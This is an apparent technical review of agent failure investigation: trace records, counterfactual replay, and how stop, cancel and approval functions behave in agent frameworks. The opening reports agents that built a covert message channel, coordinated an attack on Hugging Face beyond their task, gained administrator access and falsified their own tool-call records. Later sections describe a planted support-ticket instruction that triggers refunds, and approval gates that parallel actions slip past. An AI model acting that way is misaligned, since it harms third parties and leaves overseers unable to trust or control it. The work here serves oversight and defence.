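In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. It meant to isolate them, but many had access to the same internal service for installing software. Some agents, many of which had tasks made impossible by faults in the benchmark, discovered they could leave messages for each other there. About 1,200 joined in, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This account comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted by two investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research.

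The channel between the agents is an interaction failure. The service distributed software as intended, and according to METR it was not designed to hide users' activity from each other. Testing one agent in its own environment could not have revealed communication between two. The attack also involved model errors, since agents joined it even though they recognised it was outside their task.

The investigators worked mainly from two records. OpenAI gave them a copy of the service's stored entries, which contained over 70,000 messages and files from the agents, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' actions and written reasoning. By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators could reconstruct:

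- the order of the main events, from the first message on 8 July to the attack on 11 July and its end;
- how the agents divided their work, including one agent that coordinated hundreds of others;
- the reasons agents wrote down for joining the attack, which seemed to be mainly about learning how the benchmark scored them;
- the agents' attempts to falsify their own records.

In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the coordinating agent, often through other agents, so no single transcript could have shown how the work was divided. Nested spans would not have recorded these links either, because the agents delegated through a channel that nobody had designed for delegation.

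The selection of records also affected the result. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added 1,196 from a search for any contact with the message board, and the investigators substantially revised their report. To check completeness, they took 100 random messages and looked in the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Many transcripts were missing small parts, and none included timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate the times.

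Agents had also falsified tool calls in over 7% of the transcripts, so that the command shown was not the one that ran. All the cases that METR found were small tests and easy to spot. METR found no successful deletion of messages but could not rule it out, because agents had gained administrator access to the machines running the service before OpenAI copied the data. An ordinary trace is therefore weak evidence about an agent that can alter it. A separate record of what each tool received, stored where the agent can't write, would protect against both deliberate falsification and the accidental changes that Yang and colleagues measured.

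### What full records cost

A full trace of the stray email would contain the buyer's home address, the friend's email address and the last digits of the card. Anyone with access to the traces could read the data the shop is trying to protect. OpenTelemetry warns that recorded messages are likely to contain personal information, and allows software to filter or shorten them. But filtering can remove the evidence. If the shop replaced every email address with the word "address", nobody could tell from the trace that the recipient was wrong. Replacing each address with a consistent code would hide both addresses from most readers while still letting them compare the recipient with the customer.

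Sometimes the record can hold a result instead of the content. When Yang and colleagues collected data on a shared Linux machine, the witness ran on that machine and passed on only its verdicts, without the text of the commands. This works when researchers have chosen their question in advance, but it doesn't help an engineer who later has a different one. Chen and colleagues avoided much of the problem by using public tasks and a browser without personal data, which a shop with real customers can't do.

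Storage grows quickly because a model usually receives the earlier conversation again at every step. If each of 50 steps adds 1,000 tokens, storing every input in full takes 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 tokens, although only 50,000 are new. Storing each message once, with a list of the messages in each input, removes most of the repetition. The list must also note where the harness shortened or summarised a message, since that may have caused the failure. Records can also be split too finely. An earlier version of the OpenTelemetry conventions stored each message as a separate event, which made long conversations difficult to search, according to Greptime.

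Reviewers' time may be the hardest resource to save. The Hugging Face investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. Those agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist. METR also found that the agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and it could not rule out deliberate deception.

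METR still thinks the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without such help. For routine failures, much of the first reading does not need a language model. A short program can compare each email's recipient with the address in the customer's account, so a person has to open only the traces where they differ.

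## Testing an attribution by running the agent again

An attribution is a causal claim. Saying that step 3 caused a failure means that the run would probably have succeeded if step 3 had gone differently. A log shows only the run that took place, so its reader has to guess what the agent would otherwise have done. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a reader can't tell from a finished transcript whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. Agents make mistakes in successful runs too, so a mistake that stands out in a failed run may have done no harm.

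Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested log reading by restarting a coding agent from many points in its own failed runs. Let V(hₜ) be the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from hₜ, the history after step t. The damage done at step t is then the drop

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ).

Four judge models labelled the first mistake in the logs of 47 failed runs, producing 162 labels. For 66% of the labels, V did not drop at the labelled step, and only 7 labels fell in the stretch with the largest drop. Two of the judges also flagged mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. Restarting the agent where V had collapsed raised its expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at a step labelled by a judge slightly lowered it.

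This is strong evidence against relying on labels to decide where to restart, but it doesn't show that two thirds of them are wrong. Shen and colleagues estimated V from as few as 16 restarts on each side of a labelled step. With 16, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of up to 0.18, so small drops often go unnoticed. V also compares a step with what the agent usually does. Suppose the shop's agent copies the friend's address every time it sees the "contact email" field. Its chance of avoiding the leak is already zero before the email call, so V doesn't drop there, even though a different address would have prevented the leak. A tester has to replace the action to find a mistake that the agent always makes.

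### How counterfactual replay works

Counterfactual replay does this by restoring a run to an earlier step, changing one thing and letting the agent continue. In the warranty example, the writer invented a two-year warranty at step 3, and the checker approved the reply at step 5. An engineer who suspects step 3 would proceed as follows:

1. Restore the state before step 3, including the conversation, the files and the database. One way is to start from a fresh copy of the system, carry out the recorded actions again and check that each gives the recorded result. Another is to load a saved snapshot.
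2. Replace the action at step 3. Instead of writing the draft, the writer now opens the shop's warranty policy.
3. Let the same agents continue with the same models and settings. Nobody corrects the later steps, so the writer may still get the warranty wrong and the checker may still miss it.
4. Repeat the first three steps several times, because a model's output varies.
5. Compare the success rate with that of replays in which the action stayed the same.

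If an agent succeeds after a change to a failed run, that result needs to be compared with reruns without the change, because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt without any help. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 536 failed web tasks from the beginning with no guidance, and 6.90% succeeded within three attempts. They also reran 54 tasks that had succeeded, three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

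A successful rerun may not mean that the original problem is gone. In one reported case, a system had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but the pages it extracted didn't contain the observations. On a rerun it still lacked them, but it gave the correct answer, 30%, while admitting that it had relied on general historical patterns.

### The placebo in ReplayRCA

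Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use a placebo to separate the effect of a change from the agent's own chance of recovery. The placebo restores the same state and repeats the agent's original action, but the agent then makes all its later decisions afresh. If aₜ is the original action at step t, a′ is its replacement, and Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the estimated effect over k replays of each kind is

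ρ(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ).

Canale and Soulis call this causal repair. In the warranty example, suppose the reply is correct in 7 of 10 replays in which the writer opens the policy. In the placebo replays, the writer's draft still contains the invented warranty, but the checker happens to catch it in 2 of 10. The estimated effect is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, whereas without the placebo the engineer would have estimated 0.7.

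Ten replays of each kind leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% interval for the difference in success rates, calculated with Newcombe's method, which suits small samples, runs from about 0.07 to 0.74. If the change had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur with a probability of about 7% under Fisher's exact test. With 40 replays of each kind and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to 0.29–0.65. ReplayRCA uses only five of each, so its result for a single failure is very rough. Most of its precision comes from averaging over many failures.

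### Redrawing a step to find where a run went wrong

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, treats a run as a causal model:

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y].

At each step k, the language model draws an action aₖ at random from the options it considers likely in its current context sₖ, and a tool returns the result oₖ. The outcome y is a score between 0 and 1. A tester can intervene in five ways:

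- draw the action again from the same model;
- force a particular action;
- change a tool's result;
- edit the earlier context;
- use a different model from that step on.

Changing a tool's result is especially useful for interaction failures. To investigate the stray email, an engineer could replay the run with the address field labelled "delivery recipient". If the model then uses the buyer's own address, the unclear label was a cause of the leak.

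Shah locates a failure by resampling each step in turn, rerunning the agent from there, and measuring how much the probability of a bad outcome changes. In Shah's example, a support agent finds an instruction to issue a full refund hidden in a customer's message. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Suppose it falls for the instruction 40% of the time. Resampling the decision then lowers the probability of a bad outcome from 100% to 40%. Resampling the lookup has the same effect, because the agent makes the decision again afterwards. Resampling only the refund call changes almost nothing, because the agent has already decided.

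The size of the effect therefore can't distinguish the lookup from the decision. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, which here is the decision. That step is the last point where a new draw could have made the run succeed, so the rule is close to TraceElephant's definition of the decisive step. In the warranty example, the rule gives the checker's approval at step 5, because the checker sometimes catches the mistake. With few replays, however, the interval for a small effect may include zero, and the rule would then give an earlier step. Redrawing also can't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time, such as copying the friend's address.

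### Shared responsibility

Replaying one change at a time can mislead when two mistakes contributed to a failure. Let v(S) be the probability of success after repairing the set of mistakes S, so that v(∅) is the probability with no repair. For two mistakes A and B, the Shapley value of A averages the gain from repairing A first and the gain from repairing it after B:

φ(A) = ½[v(A) − v(∅)] + ½[v(AB) − v(B)].

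In the first case, the reply contains two invented facts, a warranty and a returns address, and there is no checker. The values are v(∅) = v(A) = v(B) = 0 and v(AB) = 1. Each repair has no effect alone, but its Shapley value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5.

In the original warranty example, which has a checker, correcting either step is enough, so v(∅) = 0 and v(A) = v(B) = v(AB) = 1. Each repair alone has an effect of 1, so the two effects would add up to 200% of the responsibility. Each Shapley value is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, as before.

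The two situations call for different work, since a developer has to repair both mistakes in one and only one of them in the other. The interaction term tells them apart:

I = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅).

| | Both repairs needed | Either repair suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Two invented facts, no checker | Invented fact, missed check |
| Effect of each repair alone | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each mistake | 0.5 | 0.5 |
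| Interaction term | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |

In practice, each v is an estimate from several replays. If all four probabilities are near 0.5 and each comes from ten replays, the interaction term has a standard error of about 0.32. The number of combinations also doubles with each extra step. Ten steps give 1,024 combinations, or over 10,000 replays at ten each, so Shah estimates Shapley values from a random sample of step orders instead.

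Shah has checked these methods only on small synthetic models with known answers. In one model, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. Those steps had estimated values of 0.44 and 0.45, and all the values summed to 0.909, close to the correct total of 0.91. This shows that the calculation works, but not how well it would work on a real agent with dozens of steps.

### Diagnosis after the fact

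ReplayRCA tests whether a model that reads a failed run can find a repair that works. Its tasks are set in a simulated back office of an online retailer, where agents pay compensation for late deliveries, process product recalls and record damaged stock. A program checks the final state, so the scoring needs no judge model. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent tended to repeat. The agent had to fail at least two of three attempts, counting the original, and at most one of five replays with a placebo at its first irreversible action could succeed. Of 124 clean failures, 62 met these conditions. Because of this selection, the results don't cover failures that happen only occasionally.

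Thirteen models each received the full log of every failed run. They were told that the run had failed but not why, and had to name one step and an action to replace it. They couldn't send the agent any advice. The table gives results for six of the models. Its last column shows how often each model chose the step that the other models chose most often.

| Model | Causal repair, in points (95% interval) | Agreement with other models |
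|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 51.3 (40–63) | 79% |
| Kimi K3 | 48.4 (38–59) | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 (35–55) | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.9 (32–54) | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 (26–47) | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 (22–43) | 68% |

The best models thus raised the agent's success rate by about half. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so their order means little. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 47.4 points when Canale and Soulis raised the setting. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model, and some of those five may have needed more than one correction.

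One failure shows how the scoring works. The agent issued a series of refunds and then, at step 43, sent the customer an incomplete email. Seven models replaced that email with a better one, and the agent succeeded in all five replays, compared with one of five with the placebo. Two others had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it succeeded in three of five replays, compared with none with the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund amount at step 42, and the agent failed all five replays. With the placebo at that step, the agent succeeded in three of five, so the proposed repair scored −60 points.

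The repairs at steps 34 and 43 both count as correct, although they can't both be where the failure began. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that an effective repair is not necessarily a root cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step may work. Replay shows that a particular change would have helped, but choosing among several such changes still requires a definition of the decisive step.

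Replay also exposes a weakness in some labelled datasets. Canale and Soulis report that Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step would be correct for 67–96% of failures in existing datasets. This is partly due to labelling rules such as Naagarajan and Streif's, which labels an agent's failure to do something at the point where it gave up, usually near the end. The shortcut does badly in ReplayRCA, where GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points when it had to choose the last step every time.

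### Live oversight

Canale and Soulis also tested whether a model can prevent a failure while the agent is still working. Five models supervised the same 62 failing runs, mixed with 25 successful ones. Before every action that the benchmark treats as irreversible, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor saw the run so far and could let the action proceed or replace it. It could intervene only once per run and didn't know how the run would end.

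| Supervisor | Causal repair, live | Causal repair, after the fact | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 | 47.1 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | Not tested | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 32.3 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 37.1 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 45.2 | 3 of 25 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was 14.5 points better at explaining failures than at preventing them (95% interval 5 to 23). Its live interventions came early, and 81% of them made the agent read something instead of correcting the pending action, so the agent could repeat its mistake later. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear difference. Since a model that explains failures well may not prevent them as well, an organisation choosing a supervisor should test it in that role.

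The mix of runs may make supervisors look more practical than they are. About 71% of the runs were heading for failure, and the supervisors intervened in nearly all of those. If only 10 of a shop's 1,000 runs would fail, a false alarm rate of 1 in 25 would mean about 40 unnecessary interventions. Unnecessary interventions did little harm in the simulation, where the agent usually finished its task anyway. The results also come from a single simulated environment, and one small model produced 41 of the 62 failures.

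### Whether a replay recreates the original situation

The main objection to counterfactual replay is that the restored state may differ from the original one. If it does, the result may be weak evidence about why the original run failed.

Liu and Lu (2026) examined this in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, using 71 failed runs in AppWorld, which simulates apps for email, phone, music and other purposes. The agents had acted by writing code, so Liu and Lu could rerun the recorded code without a model. They reran each run's code twice with the declared settings, and twice while also resetting the random-number generator before each interaction. The table shows how many of the 71 original runs both repetitions matched under each of three standards.

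| What had to match | Declared settings | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 | 70 |
| Test results only | 70 | 70 |

Most mismatches under the strictest standard came from login tokens, whose text varied from run to run. In 24 of 25 such cases, the replay still ended with the original database changes and test results. Strict text comparison therefore rejects many otherwise sound replays, although a live agent might react to the changed text. Comparing only the test results is too lenient, because it accepted four runs whose replays left different data in the phone database. Long runs and runs with repeated logins were hard to reproduce. With the declared settings, only 4 of the 24 runs with at least 20 interactions and 1 of the 30 with at least two login requests met the strictest standard.

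Even a replay that meets that standard may differ in something nobody checked. In one case, replays with the declared settings and with resets both reproduced the recorded output, database changes and test results of a run with 20 logins. Each login produced a different token with the declared settings, but all 20 produced the same token with resets. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out and tried to use the token from the first login. The token still worked after the replay with the declared settings, and the program added one row to the playlist data. It failed after the replay with resets because logging out had cancelled the only token. An agent continuing from these two states could succeed in one and fail in the other for a reason unrelated to the step under test.

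Liu and Lu did not test any repairs, so they can't say how often such differences change an attribution. Their runs also come from an old version of AppWorld and a 2024 model. They do show that "the state matched" has no clear meaning until a researcher lists what was compared.

Discarding runs that fail the check also limits what the findings cover. Shen and colleagues could reproduce 70 of 94 runs and dropped the other 24, whose output contained values that changed each time. Their findings therefore apply to runs that are easy to reproduce, and failures involving timing or chance may behave differently.

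### A proposed standard for reporting

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should support the claim with an actual intervention, or with a method validated against such interventions. The agent should continue from the same restored state with only the relevant part of its history changed. They describe four kinds of change:

- repair the errors in the history, for example by replacing the invented warranty with the correct one;
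- attribute the same words to a different source, such as another agent;
- substitute harmless text of the same length, to see whether length alone caused the problem;
- insert an error where there was none.

They also want researchers to publish a replay certificate, a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run. To measure it, a researcher continues both with a fixed script and compares the results. The reference should be the live run or a separate reconstruction of it, because comparing restored copies only with each other can miss an error they share.

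Pakhomov and Nijkamp's own experiment shows how this happens. They took snapshots of 24 states in a test environment whose tools fail at random, and restored each snapshot five times with the same random seed. The five copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the live run's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, all 24 states matched.

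The final grade was the same in every replay, so the differences didn't affect success in this experiment. But the script retried each failed tool until it worked, so the experiment didn't measure whether a model would react differently to a different pattern of tool failures.

Researchers can issue a certificate for an exact match or only for matching outcome probabilities. They often can't get exact matches from models that run on a provider's servers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, none of four pairs of responses matched, whereas a model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34 calls. For hosted models, researchers have to compare success rates over repeated runs.

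ReplayRCA meets part of this standard. It repeats every recorded action and stops if any result differs by even one byte, and its simulated world is simple enough that little can stay hidden. Its placebo also gives some protection when a restoration is imperfect, because the placebo replay and the replay with the change start from the same state. Any difference between them shows the effect of the change from that state, but only a comparison with the live run can show that the effect also applies to the original failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not yet applied the full standard, and they found no earlier method that reports the certificate it requires.

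### Where replay is impossible

Live services change between the original run and the replay. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia's interface answered a request in the original run but refused it in the replay because of too many requests. Their software avoids this problem up to the restored step by giving the agent the recorded responses. After the change being tested, the agent may make a new request that has no recorded response.

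Some actions are also unsafe to repeat, and Shah's method excludes real tools with side effects. Replaying a real refund would pay the customer twice, so the shop needs a test copy of its payment system. But a copy includes only what its builder knew about the original. An engineer could replay the PocketOS deletion against an imitation of Railway's API, but if the imitation stored backups separately from the volume, the replay would leave them intact and understate the harm.

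Rerunning the agent can't return the people involved to their earlier state, because a supervisor will remember the case and a customer will remember the message. Simulated people make repetition possible, but they may behave differently from real people, and the simulated user in the Singapore and Korea test sometimes invented facts. The Hugging Face incident would be even harder to replay, because each agent's behaviour depended on what the others had written.

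When an engineer can't replay a failure exactly, they can still test whether the suspected cause produces the same kind of failure. The shop whose agent emailed the buyer's friend, for example, can create several hundred test orders in which the delivery contact isn't the buyer, run half with the old field label and half with a clearer one, and count how many confirmations in each half go to the wrong address.

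## Stop, cancel and approval functions in agent software

Finding the cause of a failure helps engineers prevent the next one, but someone has to stop an agent that is still causing harm. The effect of a stop depends on which part of the system it shuts off. If the shop's supervisor finds the refund agent emailing strangers, she could cut off the model, the harness or the email tool, but each choice would leave something else running.

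### Where a running system can be halted

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, identifies six places where people can halt an agent system. The table applies them to the shop.

| Place | What the halt does | What it leaves | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Ends new text and new tool calls | Calls that the model has already produced | Model provider |
| Access to tools | Blocks the email tool | A harness that may retry or use another tool | The shop |
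| The harness's server | Ends the loop | A program that can start again elsewhere | The shop or its cloud provider |
| The model's servers | Leave the harness's requests unanswered | The harness, with calls already under way | Model provider |
| The processors | Deprive the model of computing power | The harness, if it runs on other machines | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Switches off the equipment | Effects elsewhere, and possibly damaged logs | Utility or data centre |

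None of these halts undoes an effect that has already happened, and they may not stop work the agent has handed to another system. If the agent has scheduled an email with the mail provider for tomorrow morning, the provider will send it even if the agent is stopped. If the agent has passed a task to another agent, that agent may have its own harness and tool access and may keep working. A stop request sent to the model as a message is weaker than any of the six, because it works only if the model's next output complies with it.

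The law barely addresses these differences. The EU's AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The provider must build this function. A company that uses the system must suspend it if the company has reason to think that it presents a risk even when used as instructed. But according to Perez, the Act doesn't define a safe state, specify who may order a halt, or require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running.

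Other countries' rules have similar gaps. Korean law lets the head of a central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, but no dedicated body exists to carry out the shutdown. No American law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system. Perez surveyed 40 laws, policies and company frameworks and found binding requirements about stopping AI systems in only seven.

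### Four conditions for a sound stop

Engineers need a definition of stopping that they can test. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, offers one for three common functions of agent software: cancellation, timeouts and approval gates. An approval gate holds an action until a person accepts or rejects it. A stop is sound if it meets four conditions:

- While a run waits for a decision, no effect that needs approval occurs.
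- An action that a person has rejected never takes effect.
- When a run resumes, it doesn't repeat an effect.
- After the software reports a cancellation or timeout, the run has no further effects.

An effect counts as having occurred once it passes its commit point, after which the tool can no longer withdraw it on its own. An email passes this point when the tool hands it over for delivery. A cancelled tool may therefore continue calculating without violating the fourth condition, as long as nothing leaves the system.

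The four conditions cover only what must not happen, so an agent that never did anything would satisfy them, as would one whose approval requests nobody answered. They also don't cover whether people approve wisely.

### Tests without a model

Khan tested released versions of six frameworks, the libraries developers use to build harnesses. For each condition, Khan wrote the smallest workflow that could violate it, using ordinary functions instead of a model and log entries instead of real effects. A model would only have added random variation, because the framework carries out pauses and cancellations. Khan decided in advance what would count as a violation and repeated every test in at least three environments, with the same results.

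The tests asked whether:

- an effect on a parallel branch occurs while the run waits for approval, so that a rejection comes too late;
- an effect that precedes an approval request in the same step occurs again when the run resumes;
- a tool that is working when someone cancels the run still produces its effect afterwards;
- a tool that is working when a deadline passes still produces its effect afterwards.

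| Framework | Parallel effect during a pause | Repeated effect on resuming | Effect after cancellation | Effect after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before actions | Not tested | Yes | Effect occurs before a late timeout report |

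The repeated effects occur because LangGraph resumes a run by restarting the paused step from the beginning. If a step emails a customer and then asks for approval, the customer gets a second email when the supervisor approves. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour, and developers can avoid the problem by putting the email in its own step. The other three frameworks tested for this keep a record of completed work.

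Whether a tool stops when a run is cancelled depends on how the developer wrote it. In the Python frameworks, the tools that failed to stop ran on a separate thread, for instance while waiting for a payment service to answer. Cancelling the run doesn't interrupt the thread, so the tool finishes after the harness has reported the run as cancelled. Tools that regularly hand control back to the framework stopped cleanly in all three Python frameworks where Khan tested them. In LangGraph.js, even these tools still produced their effects after cancellation. A supervisor who presses a stop button can't see which kind of tool is running.

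The timeout results are harder to compare. LangGraph for Python and Microsoft's framework had no timeout for a whole run, so Khan imposed a deadline from outside. CrewAI reported its timeout only after the tool had finished, so the caller waited past the deadline and the tool's effect occurred anyway. The OpenAI Agents SDK avoids this problem by not letting developers attach its timeout to a tool that it can't interrupt.

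### An approval that pauses only one branch

The most serious result concerns parallel actions. Suppose a customer asks for $400 back for a camera, which is above the limit for refunds without approval. In a single turn, the model calls the refund function and also calls the email function with the text "Your refund of $400 is on its way". In a framework with this problem, the run could go as follows:

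1. The framework starts both calls, because neither needs the other's result.
2. The refund call reaches the approval gate and waits.
3. The email call has no gate, so the email goes out.
4. The framework returns control to the shop's program, which shows the supervisor the approval request.
5. The supervisor sees that the customer never returned the camera, and rejects the refund.

The shop keeps its $400, but the customer has a written promise of a refund. The email went out before the request appeared on the supervisor's screen, so she couldn't have stopped it by responding faster. Khan tested five pause lengths in LangGraph, from zero to two seconds, and the parallel effect occurred in all 20 runs at each length.

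Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to check that the hand-written test was not a special case. Each had three to eight steps, with one approval request in a random position and one to three effects. LangGraph works in rounds. In each round, it runs every step that is ready and waits for them all to finish before starting the next.

| Position of the effect | Occurred before the decision |
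|---|---|
| Parallel branch, same round as the approval request | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel branch, later round | 0 of 331 |
| After the approval request on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

These results show that LangGraph developers can make an action wait for approval by placing it on the same branch as the approval request, after the request. Actions placed there did wait, and only actions on parallel branches went ahead. Khan ran the random workflows only on LangGraph, so which actions wait may differ in frameworks that schedule work differently.

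### How often models produce the triggering plan

This problem can occur only when a model requests several actions at once. Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two harmless lookup tools, and ran each task 100 times per model. The table shows how often a model that called the consequential tool also called a lookup tool in the same turn.

| Model | All ten tasks | Worst task |
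|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4-flash | 0% | 0% |

The rates also depend on how a tester reaches the model. Khan first used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and found rates near zero for Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama. These rates were not good evidence of caution, because the models also never combined two lookups in 90 attempts at a control test with only harmless tools. GPT-4o did so in 12 of 15. When Khan repeated the measurements through more direct services, Llama's rate rose from almost nothing to 8%. A company measuring its own risk should test through the service it uses in operation.

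Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran them on three tasks likely to produce the pattern. The models produced it in 215 of 1,200 runs, and each time the consequential effect occurred while an approval request was pending. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these runs, Llama for 56 and Claude for 26, while DeepSeek never produced the pattern. GPT-4o gave similar results with LlamaIndex (121 of 300 runs) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300).

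These runs confirm the mechanism with live models, but the rate of 215 in 1,200, or 18%, doesn't estimate how often approval fails in practice, because Khan chose tasks that tend to trigger the problem. The test workflow also put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another. If the request had come before the action on the same branch, the action would probably have waited, as it did in the random workflows. The 215 cases therefore don't show that an approval gate attached directly to a refund lets the refund through without approval.

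On more ordinary tasks, models mostly avoided the pattern. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude called tools on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Of the batches of calls in those turns, 71 contained a consequential call, and none of these also contained a lookup. The models usually gathered information first and then acted one step at a time. With only 71 such batches, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%.

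However, GPT-4o showed a more dangerous pattern in 9 of its 52 batches, where it requested two or more consequential actions together, as in the camera example. Claude never did this, but it had only 19 batches. The frequency seems to depend heavily on the task. Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each needed two independent actions, such as releasing software and announcing the release, and it requested both actions at once in all 500 runs. Such jobs are common in τ-bench, where 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks require at least two changes.

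An attacker can also provoke the pattern. When Khan planted in a support ticket an instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs, and Claude did so in 7. When the refund and the approval request were on separate branches of the same test workflow, the refund went through during the pause every time. Newer models may do this more or less often. It helps if a model tends to act one step at a time, but the framework does not enforce this.

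### Whether frameworks promised such a barrier

Framework developers could reply that they never promised any of this. A shop that requires approval for refunds has not specified anything about emails, and people use these frameworks partly to run independent tasks in parallel.

Khan answers that the claim is about a mismatch between what operators expect and how the frameworks behave, and leaves the maintainers to decide whether each case is a bug. The expectation comes from the frameworks' wording. LangGraph's documentation describes pausing "graph execution", which suggests that the whole workflow stops, and its main examples include sending emails. Khan found no documentation warning that parallel actions continue during a pause. A LangGraph maintainer also opened an issue about how the framework handles simultaneous approval requests.

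This reply is most convincing for cancellation, because someone who reads that a run has been cancelled will assume that it can't send anything more. It is less convincing for parallel actions. The maintainer's issue describes a different fault, in which a step with two pending requests runs again after a person answers one of them. It shows that the maintainers want parallel approvals to work, but not that they think the gate on a refund also covers an email without a gate. A supervisor can misunderstand what a pause covers even when it works as designed, so the documentation should at least say which actions continue.

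Khan also collected 13 public reports of related failures. Five concern parallel approval requests, six repeated work, and two cancellation. None describes an action that completed while a person was deciding. Khan suggests that operators may not notice when this happens, but it may instead be rare.

Khan's account is the only source for how the maintainers responded. They merged a partial fix and closed three related bugs in January 2026, but the issue about simultaneous requests remains open as a proposed enhancement. Khan also reported that a crash while LangGraph is saving its progress can make a completed step run again. Several developers reproduced this fault, and three proposed fixes are under discussion.

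*Stop Means Stop* is a preprint by one independent researcher, Khan, who also built the proposed repair. The results apply to the particular versions tested, and Khan checked a second release only for LangGraph. The tests and logs are available, so other researchers can repeat the tests on newer versions.

### A gate outside the framework

If a framework runs actions in parallel and an approval gate pauses only its own branch, the framework can make the other actions wait or let some of them go ahead. Another option is to check each action just before it takes effect. Khan chose this option and built SoundGate, a small program that runs separately from the framework.

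A short wrapper around each tool sends SoundGate three pieces of information: the run, a key that identifies the action, and whether the action needs approval. The tool goes ahead only if SoundGate releases the action. SoundGate applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If an action with the same run and key has already gone through, refuse it as a duplicate.
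3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

With SoundGate in place, none of the violations recurred on any of the six frameworks, and no effect escaped in a repeat of the 1,200 live runs. In 20 τ-bench conversations with automatic approval, SoundGate also let all 20 legitimate changes through, typically delaying each by about a millisecond.

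The result for parallel actions depends partly on which actions were marked as needing approval. SoundGate doesn't hold every action while a run waits. Under the fifth rule, it would release the camera customer's email during the pause unless the shop had marked emails as needing approval. In Khan's comparison, the parallel action had no gate in the framework but needed approval in SoundGate, so the comparison changed both where the check took place and which actions it covered. A shop that uses LangGraph could get much of the same protection by placing the email after the refund's approval on the same branch. SoundGate's advantage is clearer for cancellation, because rearranging a workflow doesn't stop a thread that is already running.

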